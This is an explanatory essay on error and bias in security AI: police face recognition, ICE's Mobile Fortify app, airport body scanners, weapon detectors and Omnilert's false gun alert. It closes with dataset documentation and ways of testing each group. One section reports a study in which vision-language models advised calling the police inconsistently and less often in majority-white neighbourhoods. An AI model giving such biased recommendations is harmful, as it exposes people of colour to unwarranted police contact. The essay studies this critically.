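Almost all air passengers are who they claim to be, so there is a correct photograph to match. But if the police have never arrested a burglar, the burglar's photograph isn't in their database, so every face a search returns will belong to someone else.

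### One false match in a million

Suppose a program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. If someone turns up with another person's passport, the chance that the gate accepts them is one in a million. Searching a list of 300 passengers for someone who isn't on it produces a false match about once in 3,300 tries. British police search about 19 million photographs, so for someone who isn't among them

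expected false matches = 19,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 19

The estimate of 19 strangers assumes that every comparison has the same risk of a false match. People have more lookalikes among others of the same sex, age and ancestry, so some searches would return many more than 19 strangers and others far fewer. If the person is in the database, the list would have about 20 faces, 19 of them wrong.

Good software has a false match rate below one in a million. According to Computer Weekly, NeoFace, a program from the Japanese company NEC that British police have used to scan crowds, would falsely match one passer-by in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Both rates equal one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, a search of 19 million photographs would produce 0.3 false matches on average, and about 27% of searches for someone who isn't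 in the photographs would produce at least one.

The user can also decide whether to set a threshold. NIST (2021) calls a search with a threshold "identification", and such a search may return no faces. It calls a search without one "investigation". In an investigation, the program always returns the closest faces, whether or not the right person is among them, and somebody has to look through them.

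### A travel system on an agent's phone

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) matches travellers' faces using its Traveler Verification Service. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, now has access to this system through a phone app, Mobile Fortify. Leaked emails revealed the app in June 2025. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app searches government databases for a match. These include CBP's system, passport and visa photographs, and a Homeland Security database with more than 270 million biometric records. In January 2026, Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems listed NEC as the supplier.

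ICE has therefore reused photographs that people gave in order to travel, along with a service for matching travellers, to make a decision the service wasn't built for. At an airport, a failed match usually means that an officer looks at the passport. But according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, ICE officials said that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer may ignore even a birth certificate that contradicts it. Using the service this way violates the condition Yeung and colleagues call contextual regularity, even when the match is correct.

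Even a correct match can give the wrong immigration status, because the status comes from the matched record, which may be out of date if, for example, the person has since become a citizen.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes how agents scanned a woman they had detained in a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. The app returned two different names, according to a CBP official's testimony. Her lawyers say that both were wrong. At least one must have been, because they differed, but agents who had scanned her only once would not have had that warning.

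One case can't show how often the app makes mistakes. Measuring that would require counting the scans and checking the results against people's real identities. The app has been widely used. The opinion piece *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes it as integral to an operation in Minnesota that led to about 4,000 arrests, according to an estimate by the city of Minneapolis. That figure doesn't show how many of the arrests began with a scan.

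Americans can often decline a face scan at an airport, but ICE doesn't let people decline a scan by its app. It keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In September 2025 several senators asked ICE to stop using the app and to explain how it had tested its accuracy. They wrote again in November, after ICE missed their deadline for a reply. A related app for local police, Mobile Identify, disappeared from Google's app store that December. Still, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports that ICE plans to share the technology with thousands of police officers.

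### Testing the British police database

The British government has published detailed tests of the face recognition software its police use. Forces share the Police National Database, which includes photographs of people detained at police stations. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of photographs at about 19 million, while POST, the British Parliament's science office, puts it at over 16.5 million. Police have been able to search these photographs by face since 2013, and they run about 25,000 searches a month. The company Cognitec supplies the matching algorithm.

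The National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), tested this algorithm with pictures of 401 people from acting agencies and police cadets. It put a posed photograph of each person among about 180,000 custody photographs from London's Metropolitan Police, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the same people, including selfies and phone snapshots. In another 3,914 searches, it left out the person's own photograph, so any match would be false.

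With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with thresholds. Here the false positive rate is the share of searches for someone not in the database that returned at least one person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
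| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the average for Black people hides a large difference between the sexes. The rate for white people is so low that it must come from a handful of errors, and its margin of error is as large as the rate itself. The exact ratio between the groups is therefore unreliable, although the difference is far too large to be chance. As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks, but the gap in percentage points grows.

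Suppose that half of all searches are for someone who isn't in the database (an invented figure). At 0.8, about 9% of the searches for Black women that return anything would return only strangers. For white people, the share would be about 0.04%.

A high threshold also affects groups unevenly. At a threshold of 0.9, the search produced no false positives, but it found 98% of Asian participants, 91% of white participants and 87% of Black participants. A missed match usually does little harm to the person in the picture, as the laboratory points out, but it may matter a good deal to the victim of the crime.

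The test differs from real searches in two ways that affect these numbers. The real database is about 105 times as large, which should make false matches more common for everybody. It also has a different mix of people. In the figures the laboratory used, white men accounted for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the real database has a similar mix, a search for a white man compares him with about 13 million other white men, and a search for a Black woman compares her with about 190,000 other Black women. In the test, each was compared with about 30,000 people from their own group. Most false matches are between people of the same group, so the gap in real searches may be much smaller than the one in the table.

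### The threshold that police had reversed

The Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones. The report did not come out until December 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

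Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold for matches, which significantly reduced the bias, according to the council's own documents. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month.

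That is a much bigger loss than the laboratory's test would suggest, where raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 reduced correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. One explanation is that most of the results the police lost were of the wrong people, so little of value was lost. Another is that pictures from real crimes are poor, so even the right person gets a modest score and drops out when the threshold rises. The council's figures fit either explanation because they include all possible matches, not just correct ones. Police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost results.

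The Home Office and the council wouldn't tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. According to the Home Office summary, the test found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The laboratory's table suggests that this setting is a threshold of roughly 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups were large.

Police have a serious case for keeping the leads. A search can identify someone when investigators have no other evidence of who they are, and it can help identify missing or dead people. Home Office tests found that a 2021 upgrade returned seven times as many correct matches as before. The government says the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at the results, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both must look for other evidence. As of November 2025, the council had received no reports from forces of wrongful arrests resulting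 from these searches.

But the operator's check is weaker than it sounds, because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the person in the picture, and those are the faces an operator is most likely to confuse too. Evidence unrelated to the face, such as where the suspect was at the time, is a better test.

### Systems that passed at their chosen settings

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with the same pictures in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). On the algorithm's own scale, pictures of the same person scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and pictures of different people never scored above 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 found every person, with no false positives and no difference between groups.

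The test found no errors in 3,914 searches, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.08%, by the common rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3/*n* when *n* tries produce no errors. If false matches grow in step with the number of photographs, this upper limit would be about 8% in a database of 19 million. The searches also involved only 401 people, so the uncertainty is larger than this rule allows for. The pictures were mostly sharp, and blurred CCTV images could lower the scores for the right person until they overlap with the scores for strangers. Police would then again have to choose between missing people and flagging strangers.

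Some gaps appeared at thresholds outside the perfect range. When the threshold was low enough to give false positives in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. When the threshold was high enough to miss 5% of people overall, the search missed about 10% of Black women and 4% of white men. A second Home Office summary says that the recommended settings will draw on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that police can consider changes later "as a matter of operational policy". A dispute like the one in 2024 could therefore happen again with the new software.

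NeoFace's results also depend on its settings. The laboratory judged them fair across sex and ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives were more common and significantly imbalanced, with more Black people among those wrongly matched, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

Live scanning with short watchlists can produce very few false alerts. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports the Metropolitan Police's claim of one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, south London, but notes that the force hadn't released its full evaluation. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. Both ratios are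 fair descriptions, but a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

### Training data, photographs or design?

Training data with too few Black women may explain the Cognitec results. NIST's finding that some Chinese algorithms had low error rates on East Asian faces makes this plausible. But vendors rarely publish their training sets, and NIST's reports don't describe them.

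The two tests used the same pictures, which narrows the possible explanations. At thresholds of 0.8 for Cognitec's algorithm and 2,212 for Idemia's, the overall false positive rates were similar, at 2.7% and 2.0%. But Cognitec's rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, while Idemia's rates were 3.8% and 1.1%. So the faces and photographs can't fully account for Cognitec's gap, and something about how the companies built their products must matter. It could be the training data, but Dooley and colleagues found that a network's design can also change the gap between groups when the data stays the same.

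The software's age may partly explain the bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had released newer versions and had greatly improved accuracy since 2018 for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over. A newer version may have better training data, a better design or both.

A wrong match in a real search may come from a bad photograph, a low match threshold, skewed training data or an officer who didn't check the result. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* describes a review which found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs Scottish police took between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for facial recognition. No published study measures how many errors come from each cause, so it is mostly unknown how many errors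 better training data would prevent.

### What officers do with a match

In 2025 the inspectorate that oversees police forces in England and Wales urged them to "fully exploit" face searches, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports. The government then asked it to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. Its report of November 2026 was more cautious. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), and 74% returned at least one possible match, though not necessarily the right person.

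Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found some investigators didn't know a match is only a lead and not evidence. Some made too few other checks, and in a few cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. These faults can combine, since someone whose photograph should have been deleted can still come up as a match. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on face recognition, replied that policing remains committed to using it proportionately and responsibly.

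Russell Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, mentions an Asian man whom British police wrongfully arrested in January 2026 in a case that involved a database search. Two months earlier, the police council's documents had recorded no wrongful arrests. A lack of reported cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because a suspect may never learn that a face search led to the suspicion. The inspectors also found that police don't always log their searches.

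Wrong matches can also harm people who are not arrested. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

Officers also decide whose face to check. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used a phone to photograph 257 adults and 14 children and search for them with NeoFace. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026) reports that 24% of the people they chose were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested. People from minorities were therefore about four times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests. Even software with equal error rates would produce more wrong matches per head in the group that officers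 scan more often. The force said the figures raise concerns and that it is reviewing its approach. Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, found other forces adopting similar phone checks.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police face recognition a week before the inspectors' report appeared. It says the technology helps police catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year. The inspectors agreed that the law needed work, writing that legislation hadn't kept up, which makes it hard for forces to know when a search is lawful.

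A US federal court has begun to limit arrests based on face matches. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He alleges in a lawsuit that the department's own policy treats a match only as a lead, and that the detective failed to verify it. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Osorio still has to prove his claims. It concerns a local detective, not ICE, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with treating a match as definitive.

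## Scanners, weapon detectors and video alerts used in new places

Face-matching software makes decisions about people, while other security software looks for objects such as guns and explosives, so one might expect its mistakes to affect everyone alike. Yeung and colleagues contrast a baggage scanner that mistakes toothbrushes for knives with a risk model that flags certain postcodes, which can also reinforce stereotypes about the people who live there.

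A machine that searches for objects hidden under clothing needs a standard for what a body looks like when nothing is hidden, even though bodies differ.

### Body scanners and the two buttons

The full-body scanners at American airports use millimetre waves, which can reveal plastic explosives as well as metal. A program analyses the image and marks any suspicious area on an outline of a body, and an officer pats the traveller down there. ProPublica reported in 2019 that before each scan, an officer looked at the traveller for a few seconds and pressed a pink button for a woman or a blue one for a man. The program expected breasts on anyone scanned as female and a penis on anyone scanned as male, and it could mark body parts it didn't expect as a possible threat. The officer couldn't tell from the screen whether the machine had found a weapon or part of the traveller's body.

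Transgender travellers could therefore set off an alarm whichever button the officer pressed. Other women could also set one off if an officer took them for men, which some women blamed on their short hair or baggy clothes. One officer told ProPublica that she picked a button at random, asked the traveller whether she had chosen correctly, and repeated the scan if she hadn't.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, received 298 civil rights complaints about the screening of transgender people between January 2016 and April 2019. These made up 5% of all civil rights complaints to the agency, though transgender people are slightly under 1% of the population. Complaints are a poor measure of alarms, since they also depend on how officers behave and who chooses to complain. Of 174 transgender and gender-nonconforming people who told ProPublica about their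 experiences, only 14 said they had filed a complaint.

Hair causes similar trouble. Two TSA officers told ProPublica that certain hairstyles often set off the scanners, and one said this happened more with Black women because of thicker hair, braids and dreadlocks. A 2014 government report had already found more false alarms for passengers in turbans and wigs. In 2018 the TSA asked vendors for ways to improve screening of hair and headwear to comply with civil rights law. But a senior official denied that hair searches were discriminatory, saying that officers must search when the machine raises an alarm and that she, a white woman, had her hair searched on every trip.

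Her answer explains why an officer searches after an alarm, but not whether the machine raises more false alarms for some travellers. Officers could also search hair without an alarm, so the complaints about hair searches, which rose from 73 in 2017 to 105 in 2018, reflect both the machine's errors and officers' choices.

Nobody outside the TSA can say how large these gaps are, and the TSA may not have known either. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2022) that the TSA had not assessed whether its practices sent some passengers for extra screening more often than others. TSA officials at all four airports the auditors visited thought this could happen. According to HSToday, the passengers they had in mind included transgender people and travellers with coarse hair, religious headwear or prostheses. By October 2023 the TSA had taken steps to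 record these referrals and their causes, according to Sherman's *Aviation Security* (2023). The TSA sets a maximum false alarm rate for each type of scanner, but its detection standards are classified.

The TSA has changed the software. In March 2022 it announced that it would replace the "gender-based" system, with $18.6 million from Congress, and would use less invasive searches for some alarms in the meantime (TSA, 2022). Baker's *Leidos to upgrade TSA's security screening software* (2023) reports a contract to put an AI-based algorithm on more than 1,000 scanners. A TSA official told a House panel that a new algorithm had cut false alarms by 50%, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*.

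An overall drop of that size could leave the people with the most false alarms no better off. Suppose that 95% of travellers set off the scanner 10% of the time and the other 5% set it off 40% of the time, for an average of 11.5%. If new software cut the larger group's rate to 4% and left the smaller group's at 40%, the average would fall by about half, to 5.8%.

The scanners were used for the job and in the place they were built for, but they failed on travellers whom neither template described. Whether training data caused this is unknown, because the manufacturer called its development work confidential and engineers could have written the two templates by hand.

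Better evidence about training data comes from a competition with US$1.5 million in prizes, in which the Department of Homeland Security invited outsiders to write scanner algorithms. Frizzera (2026), in *Nurturing Ab/Normal Bodies and Speculative Futures*, recounts that the resulting AI identified bombs on body parts that looked unusual compared with its Western-centric training data. The developers called one such failure "the Bob Marley lookalike guy problem". Frizzera blames the training data and the developers' failure to consider the cultural assumptions in it. That explanation is plausible for the competition's algorithms, but it doesn't establish why the scanners already in airports reacted to hair.

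### From stadiums to schools and the subway

Evolv Technologies, an American company, sells a walk-through detector that became popular at stadiums. Its sensors pick up metal objects, and its software is designed to distinguish weapons from harmless things. Visitors keep their phones and keys in their pockets, so a crowd can get through faster than with ordinary metal detectors.

The company also sold the system to schools, where people carry different objects, including large metal ones such as laptops. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making unsupported claims that its scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. When the school switched to a more sensitive setting to catch knives, the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that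 rate, staff would have to check about half the pupils each morning.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. The company said that the case concerned its past marketing and that the commission had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. That fairly describes the legal charge, but a school deciding whether to keep the scanners would also want to know about the knife and the false alarms.

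New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024, although Evolv's chief executive had told investors in March that subways weren't a good use for them. Police reported 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false alerts. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, though police didn't say whether the knives were illegal to carry.

About 4.3% of scans produced a false alert. Of the 130 alerts, 12, or 9%, were for knives, and none correctly identified a gun, the main reason for the trial. If police scanned three million subway riders a day with the same false alert rate, they would stop about 129,000 people a day by mistake.

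The low base rate explains much of this result. Some people with guns may also have seen the scanners and avoided them, and police could not count guns that the machines missed. In schools, the change in what people carried probably mattered more. Evolv has not published its training data, so neither case shows that the data were at fault. Even a detector trained on every kind of school laptop would give mostly false alerts if hardly anyone carried a weapon and some harmless objects resembled one.

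### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Camera systems search for weapons from further away and don't require anyone to walk through a gate. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that checks footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, began using it in 2023 and had connected all its schools by the following spring.

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a Black 16-year-old, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software flagged what he was holding as a possible gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times below. The part played by Omnilert's own reviewers comes from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

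| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's staff review the software's alert and send it to school and police officials |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative look at the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the original alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

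Allen and three friends say officers pointed guns at them, handcuffed them and searched them. By then, 17 minutes had passed since the cancellation.

Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun* (Underhill, 2025) adds that the company considered its human verification a success and blamed what happened afterwards. The company has a point, because the software is meant to send possible threats to people for review, and people did stop this alert within two minutes. But those people worked for the schools and the police, and Omnilert's own reviewers had let the alert through. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes this as missing the error.

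The alert system's design also made the later mistake easier. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the image. Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in this way could cause someone to overlook the text message cancelling the alert.

Sending an alert to more people gives more of them a chance to spot a mistake, but also more chances for one of them to act on it after it has been cancelled. Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 2% chance of missing the cancellation and calling for help, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance that at least one does so is

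1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 0.26, or 26%

The district said most staff received alerts only "for awareness purposes", but nothing in the process prevented one of them from setting off an armed response.

The message also sounded more certain as people passed it on. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the schools required calling the police. At those rates, of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would require the police. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software gave this object a 90% probability of being a gun. The first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon, which mentioned neither the uncertainty nor the cancellation.

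The lawsuit, filed in November 2026, uses the same finding to claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this overstates the finding, because some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

The family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, explaining that the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. Here it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. But the hospital software that predicted costs showed that leaving race out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A direct test would compare how often the cameras raised false alerts about Black and white pupils in similar conditions. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white boys, which no one can determine by inspecting the software.

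The low base rate made false alerts inevitable, and the schools had a working check for them. The clearest failure was in the response, because the result of that check didn't reach everyone who could send for armed police. Underhill suggests that the training data may not have had enough variety in lighting, shapes and colours, but no published evidence confirms this.

The inspector general recommended training staff twice a year and reviewing how many people get alerts, and the district accepted the recommendations, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Raising the software's threshold would also reduce false alerts, but it would risk missing more guns. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at a Nashville school is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to spot the attacker's handgun. No court has ruled on that claim.

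### Asking a chatbot whether to call the police

Omnilert's software detects one kind of object, while a vision-language model can respond to any question about a video, including whether someone should call the police. Its developers may never have trained it for that decision. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini and Claude videos that owners of Amazon's Ring home cameras had posted on Ring's Neighbors network. They asked each model whether a crime was happening in the video and whether it would recommend calling the police.

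Zewe (2024) reports in *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* that the models nearly always answered that there was no crime or gave an ambiguous reply, although 39% of the videos showed one. Yet they recommended calling the police for 20% to 45% of the videos. A model could also flag one break-in and ignore another much like it. Jain and colleagues call this norm inconsistency, because the models don't apply the same standard from case to case. The researchers suspect that developers had trained the models to be cautious about saying a crime had occurred. Such caution would have little value if the same model still advised calling the police.

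Some of the models recommended calling the police less often in majority-white neighbourhoods, even after the researchers accounted for the time of day, the type of activity and the gender and skin tone of the person shown. The only information the models had about the neighbourhood was the few yards visible from the front door. Their explanations used phrases like "delivery workers" more often in majority-white areas and "casing the property" more often in areas with more residents of colour.

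Skin tone itself made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues think this may be because developers had worked on that bias in particular. If so, a company that tested only for skin tone would have passed these models and missed the difference between neighbourhoods. But that difference could also come partly from the videos, because residents of different areas may choose to post different kinds of incident, which broad activity labels would not fully capture.

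That choice also limits what can be inferred from the 20–45% figure. A home camera mostly records visitors, neighbours and cats, and crimes make up far less than 39% of its footage. The models might recommend calling the police much less often on ordinary footage, but a larger share of those recommendations could be wrong.

A homeowner who connected such a model to the police would violate contextual regularity, because the developers built it for general use, not for this decision. The neighbourhood gap may come from associations in the training data, but the researchers had no access to those data, so they could not determine the cause.

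The models in the study are more than two years old, and their successors are much more capable. *VESSI* (2026) tests four vision-language models on surveillance footage and notes that research on such high-stakes uses is still limited. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the neighbourhood comparison with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap has closed.

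## Ways to find and correct inherited assumptions, and how well they work

Outsiders tested products already in use and found many of the faults described so far. Builders and buyers can start looking earlier, by checking the data before there is a model to test.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed documenting training data the way a datasheet documents an electronic component, by listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions cover why the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues recommend that the makers read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They advise against generating the answers automatically, because they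 want the makers to think about them.

Some of the questions cover choices that builders often don't record. If the dataset is a sample, the makers must say what it is a sample of, whether it is representative, and how they checked. The team with 950 flat shoes and 50 heels would have to decide which shoes it meant to represent. The makers must also say whether they kept the raw data, which others could filter again by a different rule.

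But a team that has never thought of heels can sincerely write in a datasheet that its shoe data is representative. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. In the experiment with 400 programmers, a plain reminder that the data might be biased did little to reduce systematic error, so a datasheet may not do much better.

Many dataset makers never fill in a datasheet. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. About 72% had no dataset card, the site's version of a datasheet. Of 321 cards that the researchers read closely, only 18% documented the source of the data. Many uploads are presumably experiments that nobody else uses, so these figures may overstate the problem for datasets that other people use.

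*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards, the documentation published with datasets, and found that the 100 most downloaded datasets had more complete cards than the rest. Even the makers of these datasets often left out how they had created the data and what users should consider, which is where their assumptions would appear. A complete card also isn't evidence that anyone changed the data because of it.

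### What gets in the curators' way

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) reports the difficulties that 30 people described in building datasets they intended to be fair. One found plenty of pictures from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the source didn't allow automated collection. A third offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar images, and still had trouble recruiting them.

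Curators sometimes can't answer a datasheet's questions even if they want to. Companies that supply annotators may refuse to disclose the annotators' identities or exact pay, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their background. Academic reviewers also tend to see disagreement between annotators as a sign of poor data, so a curator who deliberately recorded a range of opinions may find it harder to publish.

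Few of the curators knew of the existing guidance on fair datasets, but better publicity would solve only part of the problem. Several said their field rewards work on models and treats data as secondary. One described clients who saw no reason to care about the last 1% of customers if the product worked for the other 99%. Money also runs out after release, when datasets still need maintenance. If links to pictures stop working, a balanced dataset can become unbalanced, and somebody has to find replacements.

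All 30 interviewees had already chosen to build a fair dataset, and most worked in North America or Europe, so the interviews can't show how common each obstacle is. Builders who care less about fairness probably run into fewer of these obstacles because they don't try to make their datasets fair.

### Testing each group separately

Disaggregated testing, which reports errors separately for each group, can reveal a gap between groups whatever caused it, including one that remains after builders have balanced the data. Testers first have to choose the groups. NAIAC's *Findings and Recommendation* (2024), a draft checklist for police by a subcommittee of the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, suggests starting with those that discrimination law protects. Testers can then drop any that don't matter for the tool and add others, such as groups based on income or neighbourhood.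 If the software picks cars for inspection, testers who compare errors by race must also decide whether to use the race of the driver, the owner or all the passengers.

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss a gap, as the British police software showed when its errors fell mainly on Black women and hardly at all on Black men. But each time testers divide people more finely, they have fewer in each group. Suppose a face search wrongly matches one person in 1,000 from some group. The chance that a test on *n* of them produces no error is 0.999^*n*. To bring that chance down to 5%, the testers need

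*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 60,000 people, so recruiting directly from the group is much cheaper. A single police force could hardly get a large enough sample from its own records. South Wales Police checked 271 people by phone in 2025. Even if they had all belonged to this group, the chance of seeing at least one such error would have been only 24%.

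Comparing two groups takes more people still. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula for the number needed in each is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. In each row below, one group has twice the error rate of the other.

| Error rates | People needed in each group |
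|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

As software improves, finding out whether it works equally well for everyone takes a larger test. A small test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one.

Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. If testers make 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap. They can guard against this by naming the most important groups in advance and repeating the test on new people when a result is surprising.

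### Naming the companies

Publishing audit results can put pressure on companies to improve. *Gender Shades* named the makers of the three programs it tested: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. In "Actionable Auditing" (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the same test on newer versions and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows how often each program misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women.

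| Program | First audit | Follow-up audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved, and all three then did better than Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named. This is good evidence, though not proof, that public audits can work. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs earlier, so they may have been improving too. The three companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and may have concentrated on it. A lower error rate on posed portraits of politicians doesn't show how well a program handles other pictures.

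### Trying the tool where people will use it

Police often have to rely on tests done in conditions that NAIAC calls "relatively sterile", and sometimes no independent party has checked the vendor's results. Even a sound benchmark measures only the software. In Baltimore County, it would have counted the crisp packet as one false positive, but not recorded that armed police came even though the alert had been cancelled. Nor would a benchmark show whom officers choose to scan, or whether they check a match before an arrest.

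The checklist is for a police department running its own trial of the tool. The department first writes down what the tool is for, who may use it, which crimes it may not be used for, and whether its output can justify a search. The department then describes what officers would do without the tool, because the tool has to do better than that.

The next step is to choose the strongest test the department can manage. The weakest options are matching a few cases with similar past ones and comparing figures from before and after the tool's introduction. A department that introduced a tool in December 2019 would have had trouble separating its effects from those of the pandemic. Comparing the change with that in a similar city, or introducing the tool one district at a time, helps separate the tool's effects from those of other events. Randomly assigning cases or officers to the tool is better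 still, and the best test does this without telling officers which recommendations come from the tool, as in the Los Angeles patrol trial.

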